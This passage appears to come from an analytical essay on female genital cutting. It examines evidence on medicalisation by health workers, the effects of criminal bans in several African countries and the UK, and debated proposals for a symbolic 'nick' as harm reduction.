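In Indonesia the customary form was often already mild, and health workers appear to have made it worse. Traditional practitioners tended to do a scraping (Type IV), while health workers more commonly did Type I. In one study cited by Leye and colleagues, midwives used the more invasive forms in 68% to 88% of observed cases, compared with 43% to 67% for traditional providers.

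In the 1990s the Indonesian government moved childbirth from traditional attendants to midwives to reduce maternal deaths, and clinics then began to offer genital cutting as part of the delivery package. Nobody planned this as harm reduction. The share of cutting done by midwives and other health workers rose from 32% in 2003 to 52% in 2013. The government banned the practice in 2006, issued rules a few years later that allowed only medical staff to do it, and then withdrew those rules. Some midwives who disapprove of cutting only pretend to do it, so the baby is unharmed but the parents believe the cutting was done.

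Several researchers offer the same explanation for why trained people might cut more. A traditional practitioner has reasons to cut as little as possible if she fears heavy bleeding and the child is struggling. Anaesthetic and surgical confidence remove some of those reasons. This explanation is plausible but mostly conjecture, and the Nigerian nurses became more cautious as they learned more.

### The Malaysian doctors

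The most detailed evidence on doctors who cut girls comes from Malaysia. About 99% of Malay Muslim women have been cut, usually by traditional midwives, who make a Type IV cut that draws a drop of blood. *Medicalization of female genital cutting in Malaysia* is based on research from 2018 and 2019, when the country had no law on the practice and its medical council had taken no position. Rashid and colleagues distributed 894 questionnaires to Muslim doctors through two medical associations and received 366 completed responses. They separately interviewed 24 doctors who practised cutting.

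Of the 366 doctors, 75 (20.5%) said they cut girls, most of them babies under a year old. Pricks and nicks were the most common procedures. But seven of the 75 removed the fold of skin over the clitoris (Type I), and some of the interviewed doctors described removing a small part of the clitoris itself. Rashid and colleagues say Type I was unheard of among the midwives. They worry that doctors are replacing a milder practice with a more severe one while believing they have made it safer.

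Some of the doctors' other practices also fell short of careful medical care. Nearly half of those who cut had no training in it, and most of the rest had learned from colleagues. Almost two-thirds did not screen babies beforehand for bleeding disorders or infections. All but one of the 75 said they had never seen a complication, which is somewhat reassuring, but they were reporting on their own work and the researchers did not examine the children.

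The doctors' main motive was religion rather than harm reduction. In the questionnaire, 76% of those who cut gave religion as their reason and 16% gave health. A Malaysian religious authority had declared cutting obligatory in 2009, but the ruling was not legally binding and most respondents had never heard of it. Still, the interviewed doctors all preferred clinics to midwives because of the risk of infection, and one made the replaceability argument, saying that if doctors refused, parents would "do it outside".

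Most of the interviewed doctors also said they would stop if the medical council gave clear instructions or if cutting became illegal. Parents might well return to the midwives then, so the claim about them could still be true. But the doctors' answers suggest that many of them feel less strongly about rescuing girls from midwives than the argument implies. A doctor who believed that refusing would expose babies to dirty blades would presumably find it harder to agree to stop.

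Lack of training made up 87% of the reasons doctors gave for not cutting girls, while objections based on their beliefs made up only 6%. Of all 366 respondents, 276 (75%) wanted the practice to continue, and many wanted medical schools to teach safe technique. Such a course might therefore lead more doctors to start cutting girls than it would help to improve their technique.

More than half of the doctors who owned clinics cut girls, compared with 5% of those who worked for the Ministry of Health. Rashid and colleagues do not think money was the main reason, since the average charge was about eight US dollars. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the ministry does not offer cutting, so its doctors have less opportunity to do it.

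All these percentages come from the 41% of doctors who answered the questionnaire. The country's largest medical association declined to help because the subject was too sensitive, and Rashid and colleagues concede that they can only guess at the size and direction of the bias. Doctors who cut girls may have kept quiet about it, or supporters of the practice may have been more eager to reply. If none of the doctors who didn't reply cut girls, the share among all who received the questionnaire would be about 8%.

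### Bleeding, infection and later harm

Besides making a smaller cut, health workers might reduce harm by working cleanly, relieving pain and responding quickly when something goes wrong. People usually argue for medicalisation on these grounds, though the evidence is thin. Leye and colleagues accept that health workers might control pain, bleeding and infection, but conclude that nobody has shown empirically that medicalisation reduces harm.

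To show that cutting by health workers is less harmful, researchers would need to follow girls of similar age who underwent the same type of cutting for years, and compare those cut by health workers with those cut by traditional cutters. Much of the available evidence is testimony. In *Female genital mutilation/cutting* (Kimani, Kabiru and colleagues, 2020), Kenyan parents and clinicians said that girls cut by health workers bled less and healed faster. They may be right, but the clinicians were defending their own work, and parents rarely see both methods used on comparable children.

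Several Egyptian girls have died after doctors cut them, so the procedure is not safe even when a doctor performs it. But campaigners sometimes overstate what these deaths prove. Without knowing how many girls doctors and traditional cutters each cut, we can't tell from the deaths which group was more dangerous.

Cutting girls at a younger age could also offset some of the benefit. In Kenya, girls have been cut younger as the practice has become medicalised, and Kimani and colleagues cite research in which girls cut before the age of ten seemed more vulnerable to serious complications. Younger girls are also less able to object. Later psychological harm may be even harder to prevent. Leye and colleagues point to studies of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress among women who have undergone cutting, which sterile conditions would not obviously prevent.

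Clean instruments presumably reduce infection. Medical cutting probably lowers the immediate danger of a given type of cut, but nobody has measured well by how much, and some doctors and midwives have offset part of this benefit by cutting more. A nurse who wanted to work out her break-even point would have to guess the size of the reduction in danger, which is the most important number in the calculation.

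### Does medicalisation keep the custom going?

Opponents of medicalisation argue that it prolongs the practice of cutting by making it look respectable and safe. One of the Egyptian experts Elnakib and colleagues cite adds that campaigners have less evidence of harm to point to when fewer girls suffer visible complications.

Money could have a similar effect, since a midwife who depends on the fees is unlikely to talk many families out of cutting. A study of Sudanese midwives by Bukuluki and colleagues, in the conference collection *Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* (Richard, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), found that families wanted cutting because of social norms, while midwives were willing to do it for the income, and that it was becoming a business.

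The opposing theory is that a family's first visit to a nurse about cutting is a chance to change its mind, and that a custom reduced to a nick in a clinic may be easier to give up. The health workers in the Kenyan study mostly believed this. Other participants were divided, and some thought that medicalisation had only modernised the practice and would make it normal in the long run. Kimani and Shell-Duncan also cite Kenyan research in which families who had switched to health workers did not see this as a step towards stopping. Their view is weak evidence of what they will do for the next daughter, but it counts against calling medicalisation a transition.

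In the broadest test, Shell-Duncan and colleagues compared 25 countries to see whether cutting was declining more slowly where health workers did more of it, and found no correlation. They also found no association between health workers' involvement and support for continuing the practice.

This result is weaker than it sounds. In 17 of the 25 countries, health workers did less than a tenth of the cutting among daughters, so the comparison depends heavily on the other eight. There is also reason to expect the two trends to occur together even if medicalisation slows the decline. For years, campaigns against cutting focused on its medical dangers. A mother who took that message seriously might leave her daughter uncut, or she might look for a nurse to do the cutting. The same campaign could therefore reduce cutting and increase medicalisation, and the overall decline would hide any delay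 the nurses caused.

Kenya is the only country where repeated surveys recorded substantial changes in both the prevalence of cutting and the share done by health workers. Prevalence among women fell from 38% in 1998 to 21% in 2014. The health workers' share rose from 34% in 1998 to 41% in 2008–09, according to Leye and colleagues, then fell by 2014. Kimani and Shell-Duncan conclude only that medicalisation did not completely counteract the decline in prevalence, which seems a safe conclusion.

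National figures can mislead here because cutting varies widely among Kenya's peoples. Among the Abagusii, who often turn to health workers, 86% of women had undergone cutting as of 2014. The figure was 96% among the Kuria, where health workers were hardly involved and one participant called medical cutting a taboo. Much of the national decline probably took place in other communities, so we can't use it to determine whether nurses slowed abandonment among the Abagusii. The Kuria case also shows that the custom can persist without nurses.

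Two studies of Egyptian families look more closely at individual decisions, and their findings seem to conflict. Naguib, whose work Kimani and Shell-Duncan summarise, analysed a 2008 national survey and found that households were less likely to have a daughter cut when health workers had cut more of her peers. He suggested that medicalisation might accompany a weakening of the norm. Modrek and Sieverding combined a survey with in-depth interviews and found that doctors did not consistently discourage cutting, even when worried mothers asked them for advice.

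Both findings could be true. People may already have had doubts about cutting in the neighbourhoods where most families use doctors, so the use of doctors would be a sign of change and not its cause. Within those neighbourhoods, a doctor who doesn't refuse may still miss the chance to dissuade the mothers who were closest to stopping. Elnakib and colleagues describe how this can happen. Many parents without strong views left it to a doctor to examine the girl and decide whether she "needed" cutting. Some doctors used the examination to tell the parents that she did not. Others believed that some girls' genitals were abnormal and required what they called cosmetic surgery.

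### If the clinic turns them away

The replaceability argument assumes that a mother who cannot find a nurse will find a traditional cutter. A survey of migrant women in Italy came close to measuring how many might do so. In *Exploring support for medicalized female genital mutilation/cutting* (2025), Ortensi and colleagues analysed 2016 interviews with 1,248 women born in countries where cutting is practised. Of the women, 77% wanted cutting to stop, 14% wanted it to continue, and 9% wanted it to continue only if done in a hospital.

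A harm reduction programme would serve the women who supported cutting only if it was done in a hospital. They tended to have more schooling than the women who supported it unconditionally, which suggests that education sometimes changes how people want cutting done before it changes whether they want it. Supporters who insisted on a hospital outnumbered unconditional supporters by about four to one among the Egyptian women, but the ratio was nearly reversed among the Nigerian women. Support for medical cutting was also lower among women who had more daughters, perhaps because the idea appeals less when it involves a woman's own child.

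The survey did not ask what the women in this group would do if no hospital would help. Ortensi and colleagues expected many of them to change their answer in that case but could not predict in which direction, which is partly why they chose their statistical model. If an Egyptian mother would accept only a doctor, helping her means that a girl is cut who otherwise would not have been, whereas a mother who would settle for a traditional cutter would have her daughter cut either way. Some of these women may also have mentioned the hospital because it sounded more respectable to an interviewer.

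### Shell-Duncan's change of mind

Bettina Shell-Duncan, the anthropologist behind much of this evidence, once took a more favourable view of medicalisation. In *The medicalization of female "circumcision"* (2001), she pointed out that activists and medical associations opposed cutting on the grounds that it damaged women's health, yet largely opposed measures that would make it safer.

According to Ortensi and colleagues, Shell-Duncan has since revised her support for medicalisation as harm reduction, because her later research found no evidence that it either helps end cutting or prolongs it. That is a reason to stop recommending medicalisation as a route to abandonment. UN agencies and medical associations often speak as if medicalisation were known to prolong cutting, but her findings don't support that claim either. In a 2018 article, she and Kimani call the evidence conflicting and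 ask for studies focused on particular places.

Such studies would still have no planned harm reduction programme to examine. The closest example was Egypt's 1994 order, which lasted only about a year and left no districts without the service for comparison. A proper test would offer medical cutting in some districts while seriously trying to dissuade every family, then track what happened to younger sisters there and elsewhere. An ethics committee is very unlikely to approve a trial in which doctors cut healthy girls.

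Something like the policy exists on a small scale. A clinical officer in Eastleigh, a district of Nairobi with a large Somali population, told Kimani and colleagues that staff at the clinic first counselled mothers against cutting and performed a less severe form only if counselling failed. This is harm reduction in the strict sense, done illegally and in private. The study does not report how many mothers changed their minds.

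## What happens when helpers refuse and the law forbids?

A mother turned away by a nurse may drop the plan or find a more dangerous cutter. People who favour medicalisation usually expect the second. They also predict that criminal bans will lead families to cut girls in secret or at a younger age, cross borders, hire less skilled cutters and avoid clinics when a wound goes wrong. If bans had all these effects and spared no one, even a poor harm reduction programme would be better. But these predictions need evidence, as does the claim that cutting can be made safer.

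### A new law in a divided region

Senegal made female genital cutting a crime in 1999. The penalty was six months to five years in prison, or hard labour for life if the girl died. The member of parliament who introduced the bill said nobody would go to jail. Police made two arrests in the first year, and the authorities dropped the charges after a public outcry.

From 2004, a research team studied how people had responded to the law in villages near the Gambian border, where only a minority practised cutting and people were already arguing about it. It recorded 98 interviews, held six focus groups, and then surveyed 265 women and 82 husbands. Most people knew about the law, but few knew what was in it. None of the interviewees had heard of a prosecution, yet 80% of those surveyed thought anyone who openly broke the law should worry about punishment.

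People reacted differently, sometimes within one extended family. Among 137 women whose families had a tradition of cutting, 37% supported the custom and were continuing it, 20% had stopped willingly, and 31% had stopped although they still believed in it. One mother in this last group lost sleep over her two uncut daughters. Some supporters continued in secret without the public celebration, and some apparently cut infants, whose recovery attracts less notice.

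Women who had willingly stopped the practice had much more faith in the law's power than women who willingly continued it. With each extra point on a three-point scale of belief in the law, the odds of having stopped were 37 times as high. Because the comparison included only 99 women, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 175. The researchers concluded that the law strengthened people who already had doubts and did little to deter committed supporters. That is plausible, but a woman who stopped for other reasons may also come to see the law as powerful. For ethical reasons, the team did not ask anyone directly about breaking the law, so the interviews show that secret cutting happened but not how often.

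In one case, a Senegalese village used the threat of the law to enforce its public pledge to give up cutting. A mother had taken her seven-year-old daughter to be cut in The Gambia, where it was still legal, and the girl later told her friends. The committee that enforced the pledge fined the family and threatened to report them if they did not pay. The threat worked because neither side knew that Senegal's law did not cover cutting abroad.

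### Counting girls before and after a ban

Two later studies of Senegal used national household surveys and reached different conclusions about whether the law reduced cutting. Camilotti's *Interventions to Stop Female Genital Cutting and the Evolution of the Custom* (2016) found that enforcing the law had no significant effect on how many girls were cut. García-Hombrados and Salgado's *Legal Bans, Female Genital Cutting, and Education* (2023) compared ethnic groups where cutting was more common with those where it was less common, and found that the law reduced it by about 25% in the former. Girls also became more likely to attend school.

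Kudo (2021), in *Eradicating Female Genital Cutting*, offers an explanation for the disagreement. Camilotti looked only at girls born after the ban. She compared those born where and when the authorities had enforced it with the rest, who were also living under the ban. She may therefore have measured the added effect of enforcing an existing law, while García-Hombrados and Salgado estimate the effect of the law itself.

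*Trends in female genital mutilation (FGM) among Senegalese women and their daughters* reports that 25.2% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone cutting as of 2019, and that prevalence has barely changed in at least two decades. These national figures seem to support the sceptics, although prevalence would fall slowly even if the law worked well, because every woman over twenty in that group was born before the ban. Among girls aged 10 to 14, all born after the ban, the share was 16.1%, but mothers may be hiding some cases because they would be admitting to a crime.

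Burkina Faso provides the best evidence that a ban can help. In *The Impact of Legislation on the Hazard of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*, Crisman, Dykstra and colleagues (2016) used a 2010 survey in which about 17,000 women reported on themselves and mothers reported on about 17,900 daughters. They estimated the yearly risk that an uncut girl would be cut, dating each cutting by adding the girl's age at the time to her birth year. That risk was already declining when the country passed its law in 1996, and the odds then fell by a further 26% to 32%. They very roughly estimate that the law spared 237,591 girls and women over ten years. They also looked for similar drops in other years and found none that appeared in both versions of the test.

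There are three reasons to be cautious about crediting the law with the decline in cutting. First, a woman whose parents broke the law might deny having been cut, and she would then appear in the data as someone the law had protected. When Crisman and colleagues left out mothers' reports on daughters, the estimated reduction in the odds ranged from about 15% to 37%, but women can conceal their own cutting too. Second, the timing is slightly off. The largest one-year fall came between 1995 and 1996, while Kudo dates the law's entry into force to February 1997. Families may have reacted to news of the law, or some women may have misremembered a date by a year. Third, the government had been campaigning against cutting for years, and attitudes could have shifted at the same time for other reasons.

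Fear of prison probably cannot explain a sudden fall in 1996. The authorities prosecuted only 94 cases between 1996 and 2005, then 686 between 2005 and 2009, with an average sentence of two to three months. If the law caused the early decline, it was probably mainly by showing that the state now opposed the custom, which would fit Weinstock's view that criminal law can express a society's commitments.

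Kudo compared peoples whose homelands straddle the border between Burkina Faso and Mali, where cutting stayed legal. Over eleven years, Burkina Faso's efforts, which included radio campaigns, school lessons, a telephone hotline and a ban on cutting, reduced the practice by about 18% from a starting level of 87%. Most of the women in the sample were born well before the ban, and Kudo suspects that a growing dislike of cutting mattered more than punishment. *Breaking with traditions* puts prevalence in Burkina Faso at about 80% in the 1990s and 56% in 2021.

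Mauritania is a counterexample. It banned cutting in 2005, while neighbouring Mali did not. *Female genital mutilation/cutting in Mali and Mauritania* compared trends in the two countries from 1997 to 2011. According to a summary by the demography site N-IUSSP, cutting declined faster among Mauritanian girls born after the ban, but it declined similarly in Mali, and the law had no significant effect. The decline in Mauritania was probably happening anyway, though without the comparison it would have looked like a result of the law.

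*What interventions are effective to prevent or respond to female genital mutilation?*, a review of research from 2008 to 2020, concludes that legislation alone does not change attitudes or prevalence. It finds that laws need political will, workable enforcement, money and other programmes alongside them. Burkina Faso had most of these, so its experience is encouraging but a poor guide to what would happen in a country that only passed a law.

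Among migrants, the law may have more influence because the surrounding society also disapproves of cutting. *Investigating Factors Associated with Migration and Cultural Adaptation*, a review of research on migrants, identifies legal prohibition and fear of its consequences as the main factor in changed attitudes in Western countries. In *Attitude and intention of migrant populations in the Netherlands*, no participant intended to have a daughter cut, and about half expected that more people would do it if it were legal. Participants had an obvious reason to tell interviewers that they obey the law, but less reason to say that the law deters others.

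### Younger girls, longer journeys and less skilled cutters

There is some evidence that bans lower the age at cutting, but it is mixed. Camilotti found that Senegalese girls born in places where the authorities had already enforced the law were cut almost a year earlier, and attributes this to families abandoning the ceremony and acting alone to keep the cutting secret. This is a serious harm because younger girls are less able to object. In Burkina Faso, however, Crisman and colleagues found that the reported age at cutting rose immediately after the law. Kudo found that the country's efforts had a weaker effect on the more severe cutting that traditional practitioners perform on girls aged five or under, and suggests secrecy may be part of the reason.

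Evidence on travel is mostly anecdotal. Some Dutch participants said that determined parents would take a daughter to their country of origin during the holidays, perhaps choosing a less severe form of cutting in the hope that nobody would notice. A ban could therefore make some cuts smaller, although a girl who is far from home may have fewer people to turn to.

Villagers in Senegal said that some local circumcisers had stopped after the law passed, and most of the former circumcisers in the study said they had not trained a successor. Travelling cutters met some of the remaining demand, but many villagers distrusted their skill and suspected that they did it for money. Girls taken to these cutters may have faced more danger than before, yet several people supported the ban partly because the cutters were so poor. When skilled people refuse, cutting becomes riskier for girls whose families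 persist and less attractive to undecided families. When a nurse offers a safe alternative, the risk falls and undecided families find the practice more attractive.

### How the law treats a helper

Many bans also apply to people who help, and some apply to people who merely know. These were the rules in four African countries in 2012:

| Country | People who help | People who know and stay silent |
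|---|---|---|
| **Benin** | Punishable if they aid or abet | Punishable if they fail to prevent or report cutting |
| **Kenya** | Punishable if they aid, advise, find a cutter or lend premises | Punishable |
| **Togo** | Punishable if they take part | Punishable if a report would have prevented future cutting, though close relatives are exempt |
| **Uganda** | Up to ten years in prison | No reporting duty in the 2010 law's main provisions |

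Several countries punish health workers more severely than traditional cutters. Côte d'Ivoire doubled the penalties for health workers, and Uganda allowed life imprisonment. From a harm reduction standpoint this is perverse, because the people most able to prevent bleeding and infection have the strongest reason to refuse. The justification is that professionals have special duties and can make the custom look respectable. The strength of that justification depends partly on whether their involvement prolongs cutting, which remains unproven.

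Under Britain's Female Genital Mutilation Act 2003, cutting a girl carries up to fourteen years in prison. The Act makes it a separate offence to help a girl cut herself, or to help a foreigner cut a British girl abroad. If a nurse in London gave instruments to relatives who then cut a girl there, she would come under the general English law on accessories, which allows a court to punish a helper as a principal. The moral difference between helping and cutting may affect her sentence, but it does not lower the maximum.

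The Act permits surgery that a girl's physical or mental health requires, but in judging her mental health, a court must disregard anyone's belief, including the girl's own, that custom or ritual requires the operation. The Act has no exception for someone who cuts a girl to spare her a worse cut, so the replaceability argument is not a defence.

In 2023, a London jury convicted Amina Noor of helping a Kenyan woman to cut a three-year-old girl whom Noor had taken to Kenya in 2006. It was the first conviction for assisting, and the judge sentenced her to seven years in prison. Noor said she had feared that her community would disown and curse her if she refused. Since 2015, the Act has also made it an offence for a parent to fail to protect a girl under sixteen from being cut, but a parent who took reasonable steps has a defence. A mother who cannot stop her relatives therefore has a legal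 reason to ask for help against them.

### Reporting, and the fear of clinics

A duty to report can apply before or after a girl is cut. In England and Wales, health professionals and teachers must tell the police if a girl under eighteen tells them she has been cut, or if they see physical signs of it in the course of their work. This duty does not cover girls who are only at risk. In those cases, staff follow ordinary child protection procedures. Togo's rule focuses instead on reports that could prevent cutting.

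Critics worry that families will keep an injured girl at home if they think a doctor will call the police. *Forbidden, yet common*, a study of the Oromo in central Ethiopia, found that parents avoided medical treatment for complications, that medical staff were afraid to treat girls after cutting, and that less experienced practitioners had begun to do the cutting. These findings support the worry, but they do not show how many girls went without care, or how many would have received it before the ban. Nobody seems to have measured how often reporting duties keep families away from clinics.

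Families have reason to fear losing their children as well as going to prison. The review of research on migrants describes mothers in Canada who worried that child protection services would remove their daughters if the girls were cut. This fear may deter parents from having a girl cut, but it may also endanger a girl who has already been cut, because her parents then have a reason to hide it.

The case for reporting is strongest when a girl can still escape injury. A nurse who alerts the authorities may lose the family's trust, and other mothers may stop telling her their plans, but the girl may avoid a permanent injury. Reporting after the cutting cannot prevent that injury. It may protect a younger sister or help the girl get care, but it may also lead neighbours to avoid the clinic. Lawmakers should at least make clear that staff may treat a bleeding child without risking prosecution.

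### The Gambian ban

In 2015, President Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia announced a ban on female genital cutting, a popular custom there, but the government did little to enforce it. *Gambie : la Cour suprême face au dilemme des mutilations génitales féminines* lists the penalties as up to three years in prison, or life if the girl dies. In a survey from 2019 and 2020, 73% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone cutting, close to the level in Burkina Faso in the 1990s.

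The first convictions came eight years later, in August 2023, when a court convicted three women over the cutting of eight infant girls, according to The Standard's *The Gambia at risk of rolling back anti-FGM laws* (2026). Africanews' *'Everything was removed'* (2026) identifies them as a traditional cutter and two mothers, all of whom pleaded guilty. A prominent imam paid the fine, as allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) recounts, and this helped start a campaign for repeal. The Supreme Islamic Council issued a religious opinion that Islam requires the practice.

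The lawmaker Almameh Gibba then introduced a bill to make cutting legal again. Opponents brought survivors to testify and obtained a ruling from Al-Azhar University in Cairo, a leading centre of Islamic learning, that Islam does not require cutting. Parliament rejected the bill in July 2024.

In August 2025, a one-month-old girl bled to death after being cut. The Standard reports that two babies died after cutting, one in Banjul and one in Basse. That December, Gibba and several religious leaders took their case to the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban violates their constitutional rights to religious and cultural freedom. When lawyers asked one of the group's witnesses, a Muslim leader, about the two babies, he replied that if someone dies, "it's God's will", according to a Human Rights Watch researcher writing for allAfrica.

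On 8 July 2026, the Gambian government opened its defence of the ban on female genital cutting before five Supreme Court judges, calling a parliamentary official to testify that the ban had passed properly, allAfrica reported. The judges heard medical and government experts the next day and adjourned until 14 July, according to The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026). The challenge was still pending in early August, according to allAfrica, and Associated Press' *Meet Gambia's fathers fighting against female genital cutting* also describes the case as under consideration. UNICEF's representative in The Gambia says that a successful challenge would make it the first country to remove legal protection against cutting.

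The Gambian ban was enforced too rarely to show whether bans work. Africanews reports fewer than a dozen prosecutions since 2015, and the French-language account reports only two cases that reached court. Most Gambian parents had little reason to expect punishment, and even less after the imam's payment. The law also did not gain acceptance during the eight years without a conviction. Opponents could ignore it until it was enforced, and then they organised against it.

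Babies were also cut before the ban, so it cannot be the only cause. The Associated Press interviewed Adama Baldeh, whose daughter Bintou, now nineteen, was cut at three weeks old, years before the ban. He takes her to an emergency ward whenever she menstruates. After a doctor there explained that cutting had caused her pain, Baldeh later refused to let anyone cut his granddaughter. He belongs to one of more than thirty fathers' clubs that campaign against the custom. The ban does have some effect, since a street vendor who defended cutting would speak to the reporter only anonymously, for fear of punishment.

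### Do bans only drive cutting underground?

Some families hide female genital cutting when the law forbids it, but bans in Senegal and Burkina Faso probably also prevented some of it. Mauritania's ban apparently prevented little or none. The difference may come from how many families already had doubts about the practice and how much campaigning accompanied the law.

Even a ban that prevents some cutting could do more harm than good if it made the remaining cases much more dangerous. If a law prevents 25% of cuttings, the rest would have to become 33% more harmful on average to cancel out the benefit (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33). If half the harm consists of lost tissue and the lack of consent, which secrecy does not change, the medical half would have to grow by about 67% per case. If the law prevents only 18%, medical harm would have to grow by about 44%. Nobody has measured whether secrecy makes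 cutting that much more dangerous. If a ban prevents nothing, any additional danger counts against it, as do the fines and prison sentences that fall on poor families.

As with medicalisation, these totals don't show who gains and who loses. A girl whose parents are afraid to take her to hospital may be worse off because of a law that spared her cousin. This is a good reason to keep treatment safe from prosecution and to fund persuasion as well as policing, but a weaker reason to legalise the cutting, because the parents who keep her at home are still responsible for getting her care.

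Secrecy can also weaken the custom, because cutting without a celebration brings a family less prestige and puts less pressure on neighbours to follow. But if nobody talks about cutting, families who have stopped may not realise how many others have too. Public pledges like the one in the Senegalese border village can correct this, and the law gave that village's committee something to threaten with. A nurse who refuses can also cite a ban when relatives disagree, because an uncle who dislikes the custom may find it easier to say that he is afraid of the police than that the grandmother is wrong.

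## Can a milder or regulated version of a rite be an acceptable compromise?

A nurse who won't perform the usual genital cutting on a girl, but doesn't want to send her mother away with nothing, could offer a milder procedure. Doctors have most often proposed a *ritual nick*, a prick or small cut that removes no tissue. They hope the family will consider its duty done and the girl will escape serious injury. WHO classes the nick as Type IV female genital mutilation, so laws that follow WHO's definition forbid it along with infibulation.

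### Proposals that never reached a patient

An early proposal for a milder rite came from Somalia, where nearly every girl faced infibulation. In the 1970s, according to Kimani and Shell-Duncan, the Somali Women's Democratic Organization recommended replacing infibulation with pricking in hospitals, but nobody followed the recommendation. Later proposals concerned far fewer girls, the daughters of migrants to Europe and North America. Kimani and Shell-Duncan say these were meant for children old enough to consent, in families that prevention efforts had failed to persuade.

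In 1992, researchers advising the Dutch government suggested letting doctors offer Somali families a small ritual incision that would not mutilate their daughters. Opponents protested that the state would be endorsing the custom, and the government rejected every form of it.

The plan at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle began in 1996, when staff asked pregnant Somali women the routine question of whether they would want a son circumcised. Some answered that they would want it for a daughter too. After talks with the community, doctors planned to offer a nick with pain relief to girls old enough to agree to it. Arora and Jacobs write in *Female genital alteration* that the doctors understood that mothers would otherwise take their daughters to Somalia for something much more extensive. The public reacted furiously. Patricia Schroeder, the congresswoman behind a new federal ban on cutting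 girls, told the hospital that the plan would break the law, and the hospital dropped it that December.

In Florence, the Somali-born gynaecologist Omar Abdulcadir proposed a similar symbolic prick in the early 2000s, for families who would otherwise insist on something worse. Kimani and Shell-Duncan recount that a bioethics committee judged the proposal ethical and legal, but it caused another outcry and the region of Tuscany did not go ahead with it.

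The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, considered the idea in April 2010. Its bioethics committee opposed any cutting that risked physical or psychological harm, but it held that a nick was not physically harmful and suggested that the law might let paediatricians offer one to families as a compromise. The committee thought the offer might build trust with immigrant families, protect some girls from more severe cutting, and even help to end the custom. Its statement covered girls under eighteen and set no minimum age for the nick. Campaigners and UN agencies objected that no form of cutting was acceptable, and the academy withdrew the statement a month later.

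Kimani and Shell-Duncan report that nobody implemented the proposals of that period, though Arora and Jacobs write that the outcry led Harborview to "end the compromise", as if the hospital had already been offering the nick. The Seattle case therefore shows that some Somali mothers said they would accept a nick, but not whether they would have stopped there. Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to their daughters after the hospital dropped the plan.

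### The case for minimal procedures

Arora and Jacobs, two American gynaecologists, revived the argument in 2016. They propose sorting procedures by their effects instead of by what the practitioner does, and letting the law treat the groups differently:

| Category | Expected effect | Example | Proposed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost never a lasting change | A small nick | Permit |
| 2 | A changed appearance, but no expected damage to sex or reproduction | Removal of the clitoral hood | Permit |
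| 3 | Damage to sexual function or enjoyment | Removal of the clitoris | Prohibit |
| 4 | Damage to reproduction or childbirth | Infibulation | Prohibit |
| 5 | Other major damage, or death, even if done correctly | None known | Prohibit |

Much of the public argument was about nicks, but the second category includes much more extensive procedures, such as removing the clitoral hood, which permanently deprives a girl of healthy tissue.

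They give three reasons for tolerating the first two categories: parents' rights, respect for minority cultures, and the principle that governments should stay out of family life unless something important is at stake. Jacobs had earlier proposed a test for when a state must tolerate a minority's practice on its children. The practice must not burden outsiders significantly, must not impose on the child anything a reasonable parent outside the minority would refuse for her own child, and must not carry a substantial chance of death or major loss of function. A burden counts against the practice only if it is real and substantial. The second condition is the most restrictive, and it is doubtful that a nick meets it, because many reasonable parents outside these communities would refuse to let anyone cut their daughter's genitals, however slightly.

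The medical evidence is limited, as Arora and Jacobs admit. They infer that a nick is safe because accidental cuts to the vulva nearly always heal without lasting problems. They also cite a WHO study that found no significant difference in health outcomes between women with Type I cutting and women with none. That study looked mainly at childbirth, so it provides little evidence of whether cutting causes sexual or psychological harm. The inference about physical healing is reasonable for a clean nick, but much less so for the removal of tissue.

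Their last argument is for people who reject all the others. They wrote that thirty years of campaigning had barely reduced the practice in many countries, so it was time to try something else. They cited Egypt, where the share of women who had a daughter cut fell from 77.8% to 71.6% over five years. This argument is now weaker, because cutting became much less common among Egyptian teenagers after 2014 without Egypt legalizing a nick.

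### How many girls would otherwise have stayed uncut?

Arora and Jacobs (2016) set a low bar for success in their reply to critics, *Harm reduction and female genital alteration*. They call the strategy worthwhile if "even a few children" undergo a minimal procedure instead of a severe one.

That would be true if the policy affected nobody else. But once a nick is legal, some families who would have left a daughter uncut may accept one to please a grandmother. Suppose severe cutting does 100 units of harm and a nick does 5. A girl who has the nick instead of severe cutting is better off by 95 units, while a girl who has it instead of nothing is worse off by 5. Nineteen additional nicks then cancel out the benefit to one girl. The number depends entirely on how bad one thinks a nick is:

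| Harm of a nick, compared with severe cutting | Additional nicks that cancel out one girl spared |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

Someone who counts only physical injury will choose a figure near the top. The Brussels group holds that even harmless touching can wrong a child, so it would presumably choose a higher percentage or refuse to trade one girl's rights against another's.

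Whether the policy reduces harm also depends on where it applies. Imagine a Western city with 1,000 girls from communities that practise cutting, of whom 20 would undergo a severe form if there were no alternative. If ten of them receive a nick instead, the policy prevents 950 units of harm. But each nick causes 5 units, so the policy does more harm than good once more than 190 of the other 980 girls, about one in five, receive one. The real number at risk may be small. Ahmadu, Bader and colleagues (2025), in *Harms of the current global anti-FGM campaign*, cite research finding that migrants who expect to stay in the West overwhelmingly give up the custom. If this is right, most girls whose families accepted the offer would not otherwise have been cut.

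Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 girls face severe cutting and only nine families switch to a nick. That prevents 855 units of harm, and even if all 100 of the girls who were safe also received a nick, that would add only 500. In this case, the claim about "even a few children" is nearly right. But nine more severe cuttings would cancel the gain, which could easily happen if the policy persuaded some families who were close to giving up cutting that it was acceptable.

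The strongest case for the nick is therefore in places like Somalia, where families may also be least willing to accept it. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin raises this problem in her 2016 commentary, *Not all cultural traditions deserve respect*. She points to a Somali study that Arora and Jacobs themselves cite, in which 81% of participants had undergone infibulation and 85% intended an extensive procedure for their daughters. The failure of the Somali women's recommendation in the 1970s supports her. The shift towards lesser forms in Somaliland suggests that preferences can change, though that happened without a policy of this kind.

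A nick may also fail to prevent the more severe cutting it is meant to replace. *A repeat call for complete abandonment of FGM* (Askew, Chaiban and colleagues, 2016), written for WHO, UNICEF, UNFPA and UN Women, cites studies in which girls were cut more than once, particularly when relatives disliked the first result. If three of the ten diverted girls in the Western city later had the severe form, 130 additional nicks would cancel out the policy's benefit, instead of 190.

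Askew and colleagues also argue that a nick would legitimise cutting and prolong it, which is the usual objection to medicalisation. For a nick, that effect is no better proven than the hoped-for one of helping to end the custom.

### What a nick means, and who can check it

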